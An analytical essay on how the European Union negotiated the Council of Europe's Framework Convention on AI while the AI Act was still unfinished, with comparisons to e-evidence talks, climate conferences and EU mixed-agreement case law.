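
The cap sets no lower limit on the treaty. A treaty at 2 is compatible with a law at 5, since the bloc's members can continue to do more than the treaty requires. If the partner's ideal is 1, it will refuse anything at 2 or above. The partner's politics then keep the result below 2, whatever the bloc's voting rule or directives.

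Real treaties have many clauses, and governments can trade one against another. If talks fail, the members of a bloc with its own law keep their rules at home and lose only what other countries would have promised.

### What the Union wanted from the AI treaty

The European Commission's *Annex to the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022) contains the directives as the Commission first proposed them in August. They call for compatibility with Union law throughout. The general objectives and the aims for the treaty's substance both refer to the AI Act, and both add that the negotiator should take into account "future developments in the legislative process". The Act was still a proposal, so the Commission had to keep the treaty in line with a text that Parliament and the Council were still changing.

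Other directives concerned the content more directly. The treaty should follow a risk-based approach, with rules for both public and private entities. It should provide for supervision by competent authorities and for controls before and after an AI system comes into use. It should allow "regulatory sandboxes", in which developers test systems under an authority's supervision. Parties should remain free to give more protection than the treaty requires, which makes the cap in the toy example one-sided. The negotiations should be open and transparent, with meaningful participation by civil society and business.

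Nearly all of this follows the words "the Union should aim to achieve that". This wording obliges the Commission to try, but the Council remains free to approve a treaty that misses several of the Council's own aims.

The Council made the instructions firmer. EU Monitor's *Authorisation of the opening of negotiations for a Council of Europe convention* (2022) reproduces the Commission's draft decision, in which the directives simply "are set out in the Annex". In the adopted decision, the negotiations "shall be conducted on the basis of" the directives. The Council also narrowed the Commission's authority from the whole convention to matters of exclusive competence.

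### Options A and B

The governments' main difficulty was that the Council of Europe's first draft of the treaty, the zero draft, covered national security, which Article 4(2) TEU leaves to the EU member states alone. On 7 October 2022, the Czech government, which then held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, offered the other governments two solutions in the *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022).

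Option A left national security in the treaty. The Commission would negotiate the Union's part, the member states would remain responsible for theirs, and the two would cooperate closely. Option B aimed to remove national security from the treaty by adding five words to directive 12, so that the treaty would have to be consistent with the AI Act "including as regards the scope". The presidency explained that the treaty should then not address national security, because the AI Act excluded it. Under this option, member states would only support the Commission.

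| | Option A | Option B | Decision adopted on 21 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's authority | Exclusive competence only | Exclusive competence only | Exclusive competence only |
| Recital that national security is each member state's sole responsibility | Yes | No | Yes |
| Directive 12 | Consistent with the AI Act | Consistent with the AI Act, "including as regards the scope" | In a separate addendum |
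| Cooperation | Foresees a subject divided between the Union and its members | Members support the Commission | Foresees a subject divided between the Union and its members |

The choice was between a wider treaty that European states negotiated separately and a narrower one that they negotiated as a bloc. The same choice will arise in any future AI agreement that covers both commercial and security uses.

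The Austrian Parliament's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) lists a second compromise text from the presidency for the working party's meeting of 27 October. The decision that ministers adopted in November took its recital on national security and its cooperation clause from Option A. Yet the final treaty excludes national security, as Option B intended. The published decision leaves the directives to an addendum, so it does not show whether Option B's five words remained in directive 12. The Council may have put Option A's division of powers in the decision and Option B's aim in the directives, or the governments may have agreed on exclusion later, as the AI Act took shape.

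The Commission objected to the result in a statement that the Council of the EU attached to the file. It called limiting the mandate to exclusive competence legally incorrect and warned that the limit could weaken the Union if other subjects came up. It also argued that, judging by the zero draft, the whole convention might fall under exclusive competence. That is hard to reconcile with the presidency's reading that the same draft covered national security.

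The Commission also objected that the Council had named Article 114, the single market power, as the legal basis before anyone knew what the treaty would contain. The governments had a reason to settle this early. In a 2017 case about another negotiating mandate, the Court of Justice found that the Council had wrongly relied on Article 114. The Court refused to treat the error as a formality because it had led the Council to disregard the special procedure for trade agreements. But the case also illustrates the risk of choosing a legal basis too soon.

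The Commission was right, at least, that a Council decision cannot limit what the other side proposes. The mandate bound the Commission, but the United States remained free to ask for a treaty that covered intelligence agencies.

### National security: the United States gives way

The Council of Europe keeps governments' positions in its treaty talks confidential, so accounts of who wanted what rely heavily on interviews and leaks. The most detailed account is in Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), a study for the European research project ENSURED. It draws on seven anonymous interviews from July and August 2025, more than a year after the talks ended. The interviewees were two members of the drafting committee's bureau (its steering group), a government participant, a Commission representative, an AI expert, and one person each from civil society and the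 private sector.

According to Hoxtell, the Commission was at first unsure how far its mandate extended on national security. Its 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded military purposes but did not explicitly mention national security, and member states insisted on excluding both. Once they had prevailed on the Act, the Commission's position in the treaty negotiations was also clear, because the Council had given it no mandate to include national security.

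The United States wanted the Convention to cover national security. Any country can apply to join, and American officials argued that duties on national security would keep out governments that disrespect human rights, such as China's, unless they accepted those duties. They also thought that democracies should not use national security as an excuse to exempt themselves. They eventually accepted that the Union and other states would not change their position, and Article 3 excludes activities related to the protection of national security interests.

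This is the best-supported claim about the mandate's influence. Only the Commission representative told Hoxtell that there was no mandate, and a Commission official has an obvious interest in blaming the Council for an unpopular exclusion. But the adopted decision also supports the claim, because it authorised the Commission to negotiate only on matters of exclusive Union competence, and national security is not a Union competence at all.

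The mandate may not have caused the exclusion of national security. Lacking the power to discuss a subject is different from having instructions to keep it out. If the Commission had merely lacked the power, the 27 governments could have negotiated on national security themselves, as Option A foresaw. They had their own seats on the drafting committee and 27 of its 46 votes. The simplest explanation is that most of them did not want a treaty to govern their security services, and that the mandate reflected this. According to Hoxtell, governments outside the Union resisted as well. The mandate is not needed to explain the exclusion of national defence, because the Council of Europe's Statute has always kept defence outside the organisation's work.

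The mandate probably ruled out a trade. The United States wanted the treaty to cover security agencies but not private companies, while the Union wanted the reverse. A negotiator free to make concessions might have offered some duties on security agencies in exchange for firmer duties on companies. No account of the talks mentions such an offer, and the Commission had no authority to make one.

The Council kept this limit when it concluded the Convention. Under recital 4 of the April 2026 decision, the Commission should refrain from "discussing or taking any position" on national security activities in the Conference of the Parties. The recital is not binding on its own, but the Commission would find it hard to ignore.

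The Conference may eventually have to discuss where the exclusion ends, for instance when a police force and an intelligence service use the same face-recognition system. Under the instruction, the Commission may have to stay silent on the part that concerns national security, and the member states cannot take a position there in their own right because they are not parties. Other countries would then shape how the boundary is interpreted, even though Europe's governments cared about it more than almost anything else in the text.

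### Private companies: the Union gives way

The Union had the more ambitious position on companies. The first drafts applied to public and private actors alike, but a working draft published in July 2023 did not. From then on, negotiators debated how much of the private sector to bring back in.

Hoxtell describes two competing models. Under the "opt-out" model, which the Union favoured, the treaty would cover companies unless a party exempted itself. Under the "opt-in" model, it would cover them only if a party chose to include them. The United States insisted on the opt-in model, with support from Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. It could accept binding rules for public authorities and for companies working on their behalf, but not for the rest of the private sector.

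The reason was that Congress had not decided how to regulate AI, and President Biden's administration could act only within existing law. Its executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. American negotiators could therefore promise what the government would do with AI, but not much about what companies would do. This is Putnam's point about weakness at home. In the toy example's terms, the United States was near the bottom of the scale on this clause, and no European voting rule could have raised the result much above what the Americans would accept.

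The resulting Article 3(1)(b) is a compromise that leans towards the American side. Every party must "address risks and impacts" from private companies' use and development of AI, and must declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's own principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell calls this an opt-in. Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, calls it an opt-out, because a party can choose other measures over the treaty's rules. Neither label fits exactly, because no party may ignore companies altogether, but a party that chooses other measures has wide freedom to decide what they are.

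Hoxtell credits the Commission with the treaty's requirement that governments make a declaration, which at least forces them to state their choice in public. The study also credits the Union's resistance with extending the treaty to companies that work for public authorities. This second claim is less convincing, because the study also reports that the United States had little difficulty with the provision, which matched its own executive order.

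The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, a report by CAIDP, a policy group in Washington.

The first declarations show how much the parties' promises can differ. By mid-June 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories but only three declarations on companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, without further conditions. Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", which it does not describe. The Union will apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act, to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union. This wording is narrower than Norway's because it does not mention companies that are developing a system but have not yet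 released or used it. That omission would be serious in an agreement on the most capable models, because some of their risk arises inside the laboratory before release.

The Union thus accepted for itself much of what it had wanted for everyone. Both the August and October drafts of its directives had called for rules that applied to public and private entities, but it did not get the other parties to accept the same. Although the Commission had missed an aim set in the directive, no government thought that reason enough to vote against, and the Council approved the signature.

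The Commission also failed to achieve the open process that its directives called for. It at first wanted civil society in the drafting group. Hoxtell reports that the United States and the United Kingdom wanted confidentiality, some EU member states sided with them, and the Commission gave in. Javadi attributes the exclusion of non-governmental organisations to the United States alone. If Hoxtell's account is correct, some of the governments that had instructed the Commission to seek an inclusive process helped to exclude civil society from the drafting.

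### Why the Union could live with a thin treaty

The United States had no vote on the drafting committee, and its leverage came from the possibility that it would leave. Javadi argues that the risk of an American withdrawal pushed the Union into its compromise on companies. This is plausible, but the threat depended on Europeans wanting the United States to stay, as many did. Hoxtell lists Germany, France, Spain, Ireland and Romania among the member states that, like the Commission, preferred a treaty with many parties to a more demanding one with few.

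They could prefer a vague treaty without lowering standards at home because the AI Act would bind companies and authorities across the Union whatever the treaty contained. According to Hoxtell, European negotiators saw a less prescriptive text as necessary for a more global one, and knowing that compliance with the Act would satisfy the treaty guided their whole approach. Four of the seven interviewees, including both members of the committee's bureau, support some part of this account. That is more support than the claim about national security has, though all four were looking back at a bargain that had already succeeded.

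The compatibility directive fits this explanation, but it did not require a thin text, since a treaty nearly as detailed as the AI Act could also have been compatible with the Act. The directive made detail risky while the Act was unfinished, because a precise duty in the treaty might contradict a later amendment in Brussels. General principles avoided this problem. The zero draft had distinguished AI systems that posed "significant" and "unacceptable" risks, much as the AI Act does, but the negotiators dropped these levels early on. That removed one possible source of conflict with the Act, though it is unknown whether they dropped the levels for that reason. A government that wanted fewer rules would have had its own grounds for dropping them.

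A rival explanation is that a fairly general treaty was already planned before the Union had a negotiating mandate. On 30 June 2022 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers asked for a treaty "focused on general common principles", conducive to innovation and open to countries outside the organisation. The Council of the EU quotes these terms in the second recital of its own decision, adopted almost five months later. The mandate and the American position may have made the text thinner, but neither created the preference for a general treaty.

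It is also unclear whether the Union's concession achieved its purpose. The softer text helped attract the United States, which signed in September 2024. But by mid-June 2026 the United States had not ratified the treaty, and one of Hoxtell's interviewees thought ratification under President Trump highly unlikely. When a bloc weakens a clause to bring in a particular country, that country's next election may produce a government that will not ratify. The bloc could reduce this risk by making the concession depend on ratification, for example by offering a weaker option only to countries that ratify by a certain date.

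### The risk methodology

The aim of compatibility persisted after the negotiations ended. The Convention requires parties to assess the risks of AI systems but lets them choose the method. The zero draft was to include an appendix on how to carry out these assessments. That work instead became HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe developed it with Britain's Alan Turing Institute, and the drafting committee published it in November 2024.

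MLex's *EU Commission seeks alignment of AI treaty's risk methodology with AI Act* reports that the Commission wanted the method to match EU law. The practical reason is that European suppliers of AI systems already have to manage risks under the AI Act, and a different method under the treaty could mean a second set of documents for the same product. A voluntary method can also gain influence if the Conference of the Parties starts to use it as a standard for good practice.

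Here too, alignment with the AI Act has a drawback for other countries. Hoxtell points out that HUDERIA is open to any state, even one that has not signed the treaty, and that its flexibility is part of its appeal. Closer alignment would create less work for European companies, but a government that used HUDERIA in Uruguay, for example, would have to adopt more of the categories that the Union designed for its own market.

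## Negotiating abroad while the law at home is unfinished

The Commission negotiated the Framework Convention while Parliament and the Council were still writing the AI Act. An unfinished law at home can affect a treaty before, during and after the talks. Other countries may have to wait until the bloc has a mandate or a law. Once talks begin, the bloc's negotiator may try to fit the treaty to the draft law. After the treaty text is final, legislators may change the law, and the bloc would then carry out its promises under different rules from the ones its partners had in mind.

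### Seven lost weeks in the AI talks

The Council of Europe's drafting committee held its second session in Strasbourg from 21 to 23 September 2022. The Commission had asked for a mandate five weeks earlier, but the Council of the EU had not yet decided. According to the Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting* (2023), the EU delegation told the committee that, without that decision, neither the Commission nor any EU member state could take an official position on the zero draft, and they could only ask questions. The delegation also said it was difficult to negotiate the treaty and the AI Act at the same time.

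Governments with 27 of the committee's 46 votes therefore could not say what they wanted. The committee read through most of the zero draft anyway, and other countries gave their views. Several delegations, particularly from outside Europe, wanted to discuss the treaty's overall direction before its details. Some argued that it should deal mainly with public authorities, which is close to what the negotiators eventually agreed. The Union's silence that week probably did not decide the outcome, because the Commission had another 18 months to argue against that focus. But the Union missed the first discussion of what later became its main dispute with Washington.

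The committee had planned its next session for 23 to 25 November. Several delegations asked for a few more weeks, citing other events and the need to coordinate their positions, and the committee moved the session to 11 January 2023. *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022), a commentary by Global Partners Digital, a human rights group that observed the talks, attributes the postponement to the Union alone, while the official record attributes it to several delegations. But Hoxtell reports that Commission officials deliberately slowed the negotiations until they had a mandate. Two interviewees support this, including one who represented the Commission, which had little reason to invent it.

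The Council of the EU adopted the mandate on 21 November, two days before the cancelled session was due to open. The Commission could legally have negotiated that week, but it would have had almost no time to consult the member states.

The wait also left EU governments awkwardly placed between two sets of obligations. The Council of Europe's *2nd Bureau Meeting* (2022) records that Jan Kleijssen, a senior official there, told the committee's steering group on 4 November that the organisation's members were legally bound by the deadlines its Committee of Ministers had set. All 27 EU governments were members, but they could not help meet the deadline until Brussels had acted.

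When the talks resumed, the committee began with the easier parts. In January, delegations discussed working methods, the risk methodology and final provisions such as signature and entry into force (Council of Europe, *3rd Plenary Meeting*, 2023). The chair had finished a revised draft only the week before and did not ask for comments on its substance. In February, delegations turned to the preamble and the follow-up mechanism (Council of Europe, *4th Plenary Meeting*, 2023). The committee reached scope, private companies and national security only at its session of 19 to 21 April, almost seven months after the September session (Council of Europe, *5th Plenary Meeting*, 2023). This timing fits Hoxtell's judgement that negotiations did not begin in earnest until the spring.

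### The objections, and the Commission's case

Civil society groups protested in a joint statement, published by CAIDP, that the Union had in effect suspended its members' participation in talks those members had spent two years helping to prepare. "There is no pause button for the deployment of AI systems", they wrote. They accepted that the AI Act and the treaty overlapped, but argued that the ministries responsible for fundamental rights, which produced the treaty, did not need to wait for the single-market ministries, which produced the Act.

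Global Partners Digital added that the delay would most harm people outside the Union. Europeans would get the AI Act in any case, while people in other countries might have no binding rules until the treaty took effect. This objection is the most persuasive, because those countries' governments had no influence over the Council's timetable in Brussels.

The Commission proposed working on less controversial parts of the text during the wait, and in public it stressed consistency. The European Commission's *Negotiations for an international convention on AI proceed* (2023) explains that the AI Act would implement the treaty if the Union joined. If the two texts conflicted, the Union would have to amend a new law or break a new treaty. That is a good reason to coordinate, but not necessarily for governments to keep silent. The Commission could have worked from general principles, which the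 treaty eventually relied on anyway.

The postponement delayed the negotiations by seven weeks. The committee approved the text on 14 March 2024, about four months after the deadline of 15 November 2023, but much of this overrun had causes other than the postponement. By June 2023, many delegations thought that the committee had planned too few sessions for such a complex text, according to the Council of Europe's *6th Plenary Meeting* (2023). The seven-week delay was also short compared with the two years that the Union later took to ratify.

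Still, the later timetable suited the Union. At the January session, its representatives said several times that the schedule was ambitious and that the committee might not finish on time, according to *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by the International Chamber of Commerce, a business observer. A delay meant the treaty might follow the AI Act. By June, Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) described the two timetables as "fully aligned". Parliament and the Council reached a deal on the Act on 9 December 2023, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, three months before the treaty text was ready. The Act was therefore nearly settled while the Commission negotiated the last months of the treaty. It is unclear whether the Commission planned the later stages of the delay or merely benefited from a slow committee.

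### Electronic evidence: a mandate without a law

The Union's talks with the United States on electronic evidence were delayed for longer, and the delay did more damage. The talks concern police access to emails and other data held by companies in another country. Propp (2022), a former legal counsellor at the American mission to the Union, asks whether the moment for an agreement has passed. The article cites a Commission estimate that 85% of criminal investigations in the Union require electronic evidence, and that in two-thirds of those cases a provider in another jurisdiction holds it.

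Under the traditional procedure, a prosecutor sends a request for data through a central authority at home to its counterpart abroad, which obtains the data under that country's law. This can take months. In 2018 the United States and the European Union both set out to let investigators send orders directly to the company holding the data. The United States passed the CLOUD Act, which allows it to make agreements for this purpose with selected countries. Without such an agreement, American law forbids companies to give the content of communications directly to a foreign government. The European Commission proposed an e-Evidence Regulation for use within the Union.

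Here the Commission did have a mandate, which ministers endorsed on 6 June 2019, and formal talks began on 26 September, according to Wahl (2019), in *E-Evidence*. But the Commission intended to use its own unfinished proposals as the baseline for the agreement, as EUbusiness reports. Parliament and the member states then argued for years over those proposals, mainly about civil liberties. Tying the agreement to them delayed the talks, because the Commission could not tell the Americans what safeguards the Union would eventually require. The last round before the break took place in March 2020, according to Agence Europe's *Transatlantic agreement on access to electronic evidence*, and Propp still described the talks as frozen in June 2022.

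The Union adopted its regulation in the summer of 2023, more than three years after that round. The negotiators then made progress but had not finished when the American administration changed in January 2025. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), based partly on a May 2026 workshop of officials, companies and researchers, reports that participants considered the talks substantially advanced before the change and frozen after it. The cause was now political, as relations had deteriorated over technology rules and American demands for control of Greenland. A meeting of justice and home affairs ministers from both sides, planned for late June 2026, disappeared from the public calendar without explanation.

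The talks were still frozen in mid-August 2026, and the e-Evidence Regulation began to apply on 18 August. European authorities can now send orders directly to American providers, while American law may forbid those providers to comply. Many member states had also not yet passed the accompanying national laws. Ireland, where most of the large foreign technology companies have their European base, passed its own only on 15 July.

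An earlier European law might not have produced an agreement. The United States was slow with other partners too, and its 2019 agreement with Britain had still not taken effect by June 2022. But more than three years in which the United States was willing to negotiate passed before the Union's own law was ready, leaving about 18 months. For AI, a mandate may not be enough if the negotiator also needs Parliament and the Council to agree on a law on the same subject. A partner estimating how long it will wait should look at the timetables for both the negotiations and the law.

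### Anchoring: four climate conferences

The AI Act anchored the Framework Convention early. The zero draft's definitions already took account of those being developed in the Union, and in January 2023 the Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, named consistency with the Act as part of the "final goal" (*EU participates actively in Council of Europe negotiations*, 2023). The effects of anchoring are easier to judge in climate policy, where the Union has repeatedly gone to conferences with an emissions target its members had already agreed. An early internal deal can make the Union's offer credible, but it can also leave the negotiator with nothing to trade, because the other side will get the European emissions cut whatever it does.

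In March 1997, nine months before the Kyoto conference, the environment ministers of the EU's 15 member states agreed to propose that industrialised countries cut three greenhouse gases to 15% below 1990 levels by 2010. They also agreed on a target for each member, with richer members cutting deeply so that poorer ones could grow. But these targets added up to a cut of only about 10%, and the ministers had not decided who would deliver the rest.

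At Kyoto the Union accepted an 8% cut across six gases for 2008 to 2012. The United States accepted 7% and Japan 6%. In June 1998 the member states again divided the Union's cut among themselves, and they later made the new shares legally binding.

| Member state | Share agreed in March 1997 | Share agreed in June 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | −25% | −21% |
| United Kingdom | −10% | −12.5% |
| France | 0% | 0% |
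| Spain | +17% | +15% |
| Portugal | +40% | +27% |

The early deal strengthened the Union's negotiating position. The Union could show that its members backed most of the cut it offered, which was well above what Washington and Tokyo had proposed. It also had room to make concessions, because the 15% cut was not yet law and no government would lose anything by giving up the last five points. But other rich countries objected that the Union wanted them to accept a uniform cut while it let Portugal's emissions rise by 40%. The United States accepted a 7% cut but never ratified the protocol, and it is unclear how much the European offer influenced it, because changes in what counted towards the targets made that cut easier to accept.

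In March 2007 the European Union's leaders promised to cut emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered to cut them by 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. The Union had written the 20% target into law by the time of the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009.

The Union could therefore bargain only with the remaining ten percentage points, roughly 0.55 billion tonnes a year, or a little over 1% of world emissions. The offer did not define "comparable". Several member states also opposed going to 30%, so other governments could doubt that the Union would raise its target if they met the condition. President Obama settled the core of the Copenhagen Accord with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa, without the Europeans present, and the Union stayed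 at 20%.

This is the clearest case of an internal deal that left the Union little to trade. But the Union might have had no more influence even if it had kept the whole 30% to bargain with. The US government could not promise more than the Senate would accept, and China did not want a binding target, whatever the Union offered.

On 24 October 2014, almost 14 months before the 2015 Paris climate conference ended, European leaders agreed to cut emissions by at least 40% by 2030. The deal included money and free emission allowances for poorer members, which made the target hard to renegotiate. The leaders still said they would return to the subject after the conference.

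This time a fixed number did less harm, because in the Paris system each country set its own target and the talks were about common rules, such as how often countries should submit new targets. Nobody expected the Union to raise its target by five points in return for a concession from India. With its target settled, the Union could spend 2015 gathering allies for regular reviews, and could tell them what Europe would do. The early deal probably helped, though the joint announcement by the United States and China in November 2014 did more to make an agreement possible. The Union did not raise its 2030 target to 55% until December 2020.

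The Union was late in setting its 2035 emissions target for COP30, the UN climate conference held in Belém, Brazil, in 2025. Its ministers could not agree on a target that September, so they sent the United Nations a statement of intent with a range of cuts from 66.25% to 72.5%. The range reflected a disagreement about the target for 2040. The lower figure is on a straight line from the 55% cut due in 2030 to net zero emissions in 2050, and the higher figure is on a straight line from 55% to the 90% cut that the Commission wanted for 2040.

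Ministers settled both targets after overnight talks on 5 November, five days before the conference opened. They kept the range for 2035 and accepted 90% for 2040, of which up to five percentage points could come from carbon credits bought abroad. The 2040 target still needed Parliament's agreement.

The delay did not give the negotiators more to trade. They arrived with a compromise too delicate to reopen, after spending most of the year unable to tell other governments what the Union would do. When China announced its target in September, the Union had only a range. The late deal did spare the Union the embarrassment of arriving without a formal target.

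These cases suggest that the legal status of the internal deal matters more than its date. The Union went to Kyoto with a proposal that it could still partly withdraw, but by Copenhagen it had a law, and other governments did not need to offer concessions for what European law already required. The AI Act is more like the Copenhagen case. An outside country knows that European companies have to follow the Act with or without a treaty, so it has little reason to offer anything in return. The Union has more to bargain with on subjects that its legislators have not yet settled, but its negotiator's promises on those subjects are also less reliable. When a treaty lets each party choose its own measures, as the Paris Agreement does, an existing law is useful mainly as an example.

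### A moving target: the AI Act changes during ratification

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to simplify the AI Act's rules for businesses. By then the Union had signed the Framework Convention, and the Commission had proposed to conclude it. Both procedures continued through the spring of 2026. Parliament consented to the treaty on 11 March, and two days later the Council of the EU agreed its position on amending the AI Act, which would implement the treaty.

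The Council concluded the treaty on 21 April. On 28 April, negotiators for Parliament and the Council failed to settle the amendments after 12 hours of talks. They already agreed on postponing the rules for high-risk systems, according to *AI Act Omnibus* (Casovan, 2026), but disagreed about AI inside products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, machinery, toys and connected cars. Parliament wanted those laws, rather than the Act, to govern such systems. Casovan writes that the Council and the Commission resisted this, but people who spoke to Foo (2026) for *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* said that some member states also wanted the exemption.

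Supporters of the exemption wanted to spare manufacturers from complying with two sets of rules. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that they included the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the engineering company Siemens. Brando Benifei, a senior member of Parliament who works on AI, objected that a complete shift would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics". Negotiators needed to agree before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to start applying, and companies did not know whether to prepare for them.

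Negotiators reached a deal on the amendments on 7 May. The Union ratified the Framework Convention on 15 May, and the Council gave the amendments final approval on 29 June. Under the compromise, the Act still covers AI in regulated products, but the Commission can use implementing acts to limit the Act's application where a product law already has similar requirements for AI.

| Rules | Original date | New date |
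|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for national regulatory sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The amendments loosened some of the Act's rules and tightened others. According to the Council of the EU, they ban AI practices that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Negotiators also restored a requirement that providers register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk category, and clarified the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, over systems built by the same company as the underlying general-purpose model.

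### What a changing law does to the treaty

The Union has told its treaty partners that it will apply the Convention's principles and obligations to private companies through the AI Act. Suppose the Convention, which calls for oversight, risk assessment and remedies, enters into force in early 2027, and a company in the Union sells software that ranks job applicants. The Act's detailed duties on risk management, human oversight and record-keeping will not apply to that software until December 2027. Until then, the Union would have to rely on its other laws, such as those on data protection and equal treatment, as its decision to conclude the treaty allows.

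The postponement would probably not put the Union in breach of the Convention, because the Convention's duties are general and parties may adapt their measures to the severity of the risk. If the negotiators had copied the Act's high-risk rules into the treaty in 2024, with the dates that then applied, the Union would have had to ask every other party to agree to an amendment or keep to the old timetable. Postponing the dates in the Act would not have excused a breach, because under a settled rule of treaty law a party cannot rely on its own legislation as an excuse.

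The Convention's requirements are limited, so the Union's legislators can delay or weaken its AI rules with less risk of breaching the treaty. This is a weakness for the Union's partners. A government that signed in September 2024 because it expected European companies to face strict rules from August 2026 cannot use the Convention to hold the Union to that date. It can object only if the Union's law falls below the Convention's own standard, which is low and imprecise.

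The amendments do not appear to weaken the legal argument for the Union joining alone, because where a product law replaces part of the AI Act, the rules still come from the Union. If a repeal instead returned a subject to national legislatures, the Union would still be bound by the treaty but might no longer have a law to carry it out.

A partner that depends on a particular European rule can ask for the treaty to include it, with a date. The Union has reason to refuse, because that would limit what Parliament and the Council could later change. A less demanding clause would require each party to notify the others before changing the law it uses to implement the treaty, and to explain how it will meet its obligations in the meantime. In the spring of 2026, such a clause would have required the Union to explain the new timetable to the other signatories before companies could begin to rely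 on it.

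## Agreements shared with member states, and clauses that let a bloc join

A mixed agreement is a treaty to which both the Union and its member states are parties. It can include promises that the Union has no power to make alone, such as limits on how intelligence services use AI. But all 27 states normally have to ratify it before it fully enters into force, so a single national parliament can hold it up.

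### When a treaty has to be mixed

The Court of Justice ruled in Case C-600/14, *Germany v Council*, that a subject of shared competence does not always need a treaty shared with member states. Niedźwiedź (2019), in *Case C-600/14 Germany v Council (OTIF)*, summarises the ruling as "shared is not always mixed".

The case concerned an international convention on carriage by rail, with 49 member states, which the Union had joined in 2011. In June 2014 a committee of the rail organisation was due to vote on changes to the rules for contracts on carrying goods and using wagons and track. The Council adopted a Union position, which Germany voted against and then challenged in court. The Union had passed no laws on these contracts, and Germany argued that in a field of shared competence the Union could act internationally only once its competence had become exclusive. Otherwise, Germany said, the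 Council could make law through an international committee and bypass the European Parliament. The judges rejected this argument in December 2017. They found that the Union had power over transport, that the changes served the aims of its transport policy, and that it did not need to have passed an internal law first.

The Union can therefore conclude an AI treaty on a subject within its powers before it has legislated on that subject, if enough governments in the Council agree. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar explained in the same case that a treaty has to be mixed only if it includes a part that falls exclusively within the member states' powers and is more than ancillary.

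| Power over the treaty's content | Who concludes it | Is there a choice? |
|---|---|---|
| All exclusive to the Union | The Union alone | Only if the Union empowers its members to join |
| Shared, or partly shared and partly exclusive to the Union | The Union alone, or the Union with its members | Yes, the Council decides |
| A substantial part belongs only to the member states | The Union with its members | No |

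Most disputes arise where the Council has a choice. In the Antarctic case, Advocate General Juliane Kokott remarked on the "astonishing passion" of both sides. The Commission accused the Council of searching compulsively for legal grounds that would let the member states take part, and the Council accused the Commission of wanting to keep them out at all costs. In her opinion to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Kokott concluded that the Council had confused shared competence with joint action. She also thought that once the Union fully uses a shared power in an international body, its member states may no longer act alongside it. The judges decided the case on other grounds, so this stricter view is not settled law. A Council that wants a mixed AI agreement for political reasons would still be safer if it specified which part of the subject it was leaving to the member states.

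### Singapore: two subjects out of a whole agreement

The Union and Singapore initialled a free trade agreement in September 2013. Besides tariffs, it covered investment, public procurement, competition and sustainable development. The Commission and Parliament thought the Union could conclude it alone, but 24 of the 28 member governments at the time sent the Court written observations, and all 24 disagreed.

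The Court of Justice of the European Union gave its answer, Opinion 2/15, in May 2017. The table follows the Court's account in *The free trade agreement with Singapore ...* (2017).

| Chapters | Subject | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| 2–6 | Trade in goods | Exclusive |
| 7 | Renewable energy generation | Exclusive |
| 8 | Services, including all transport | Exclusive |
| 9, section A | Protection of direct investment | Exclusive |
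| 9, section A | Protection of portfolio investment, made without seeking control of a company | Shared |
| 9, section B | Disputes between investors and states | Shared |
| 10–13 | Procurement, intellectual property, competition, sustainable development | Exclusive |
| 1 and 14–17 | Definitions, transparency, disputes between the parties, mediation, final provisions | Exclusive, except where they serve the shared parts of chapter 9 |

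The Commission had won on nearly every point, but the Union still could not conclude the agreement alone. The last row shows that a small shared element can make other chapters partly shared too. IPPT's *Free Trade Agreement between the EU and Singapore ...* reproduces the operative part of the opinion, in which even the general chapters are partly shared because they also apply to investment.

Portfolio investment was shared because the agreement would not affect any existing Union rules. In C-600/14, later the same year, the Court explained that the Union could not conclude this part alone because the Council had no majority for it. A different Council could have decided otherwise. Investor disputes, the other shared subject, were harder because the agreement would have taken cases away from national courts, and the Court held that this required the member states' consent.

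That second finding could affect AI treaties. A treaty might let a company challenge a national ban on its AI model before an international tribunal instead of the national courts. By the reasoning in Opinion 2/15, that one clause would require all 27 member states to ratify the treaty, even if the rest of it fell entirely within the Union's competence.

The European Commission responded by splitting the Singapore deal into a free trade agreement and an investment protection agreement. The trade agreement took effect in November 2019 without approval from national parliaments, but the investment agreement still needed all of them to approve it.

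### Canada: a region of 3.6 million people

The Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) with Canada kept trade and investment protection in one agreement. Negotiations ran from 2009 to 2014. The Commission believed that the Union could conclude CETA alone, but in July 2016 it gave in to the member states' governments and proposed a mixed agreement. Opinion 2/15 later showed that CETA's investment tribunal would have required a mixed agreement anyway.

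Belgium's federal government could not sign without the consent of its regions. On 14 October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, the French-speaking south with about 3.6 million people, refused consent, objecting mainly to the investment tribunal and competition for farmers. Canada and the Union had to postpone the signing summit planned for 27 October. The Belgians reached a compromise that day, and the signing took place on 30 October.

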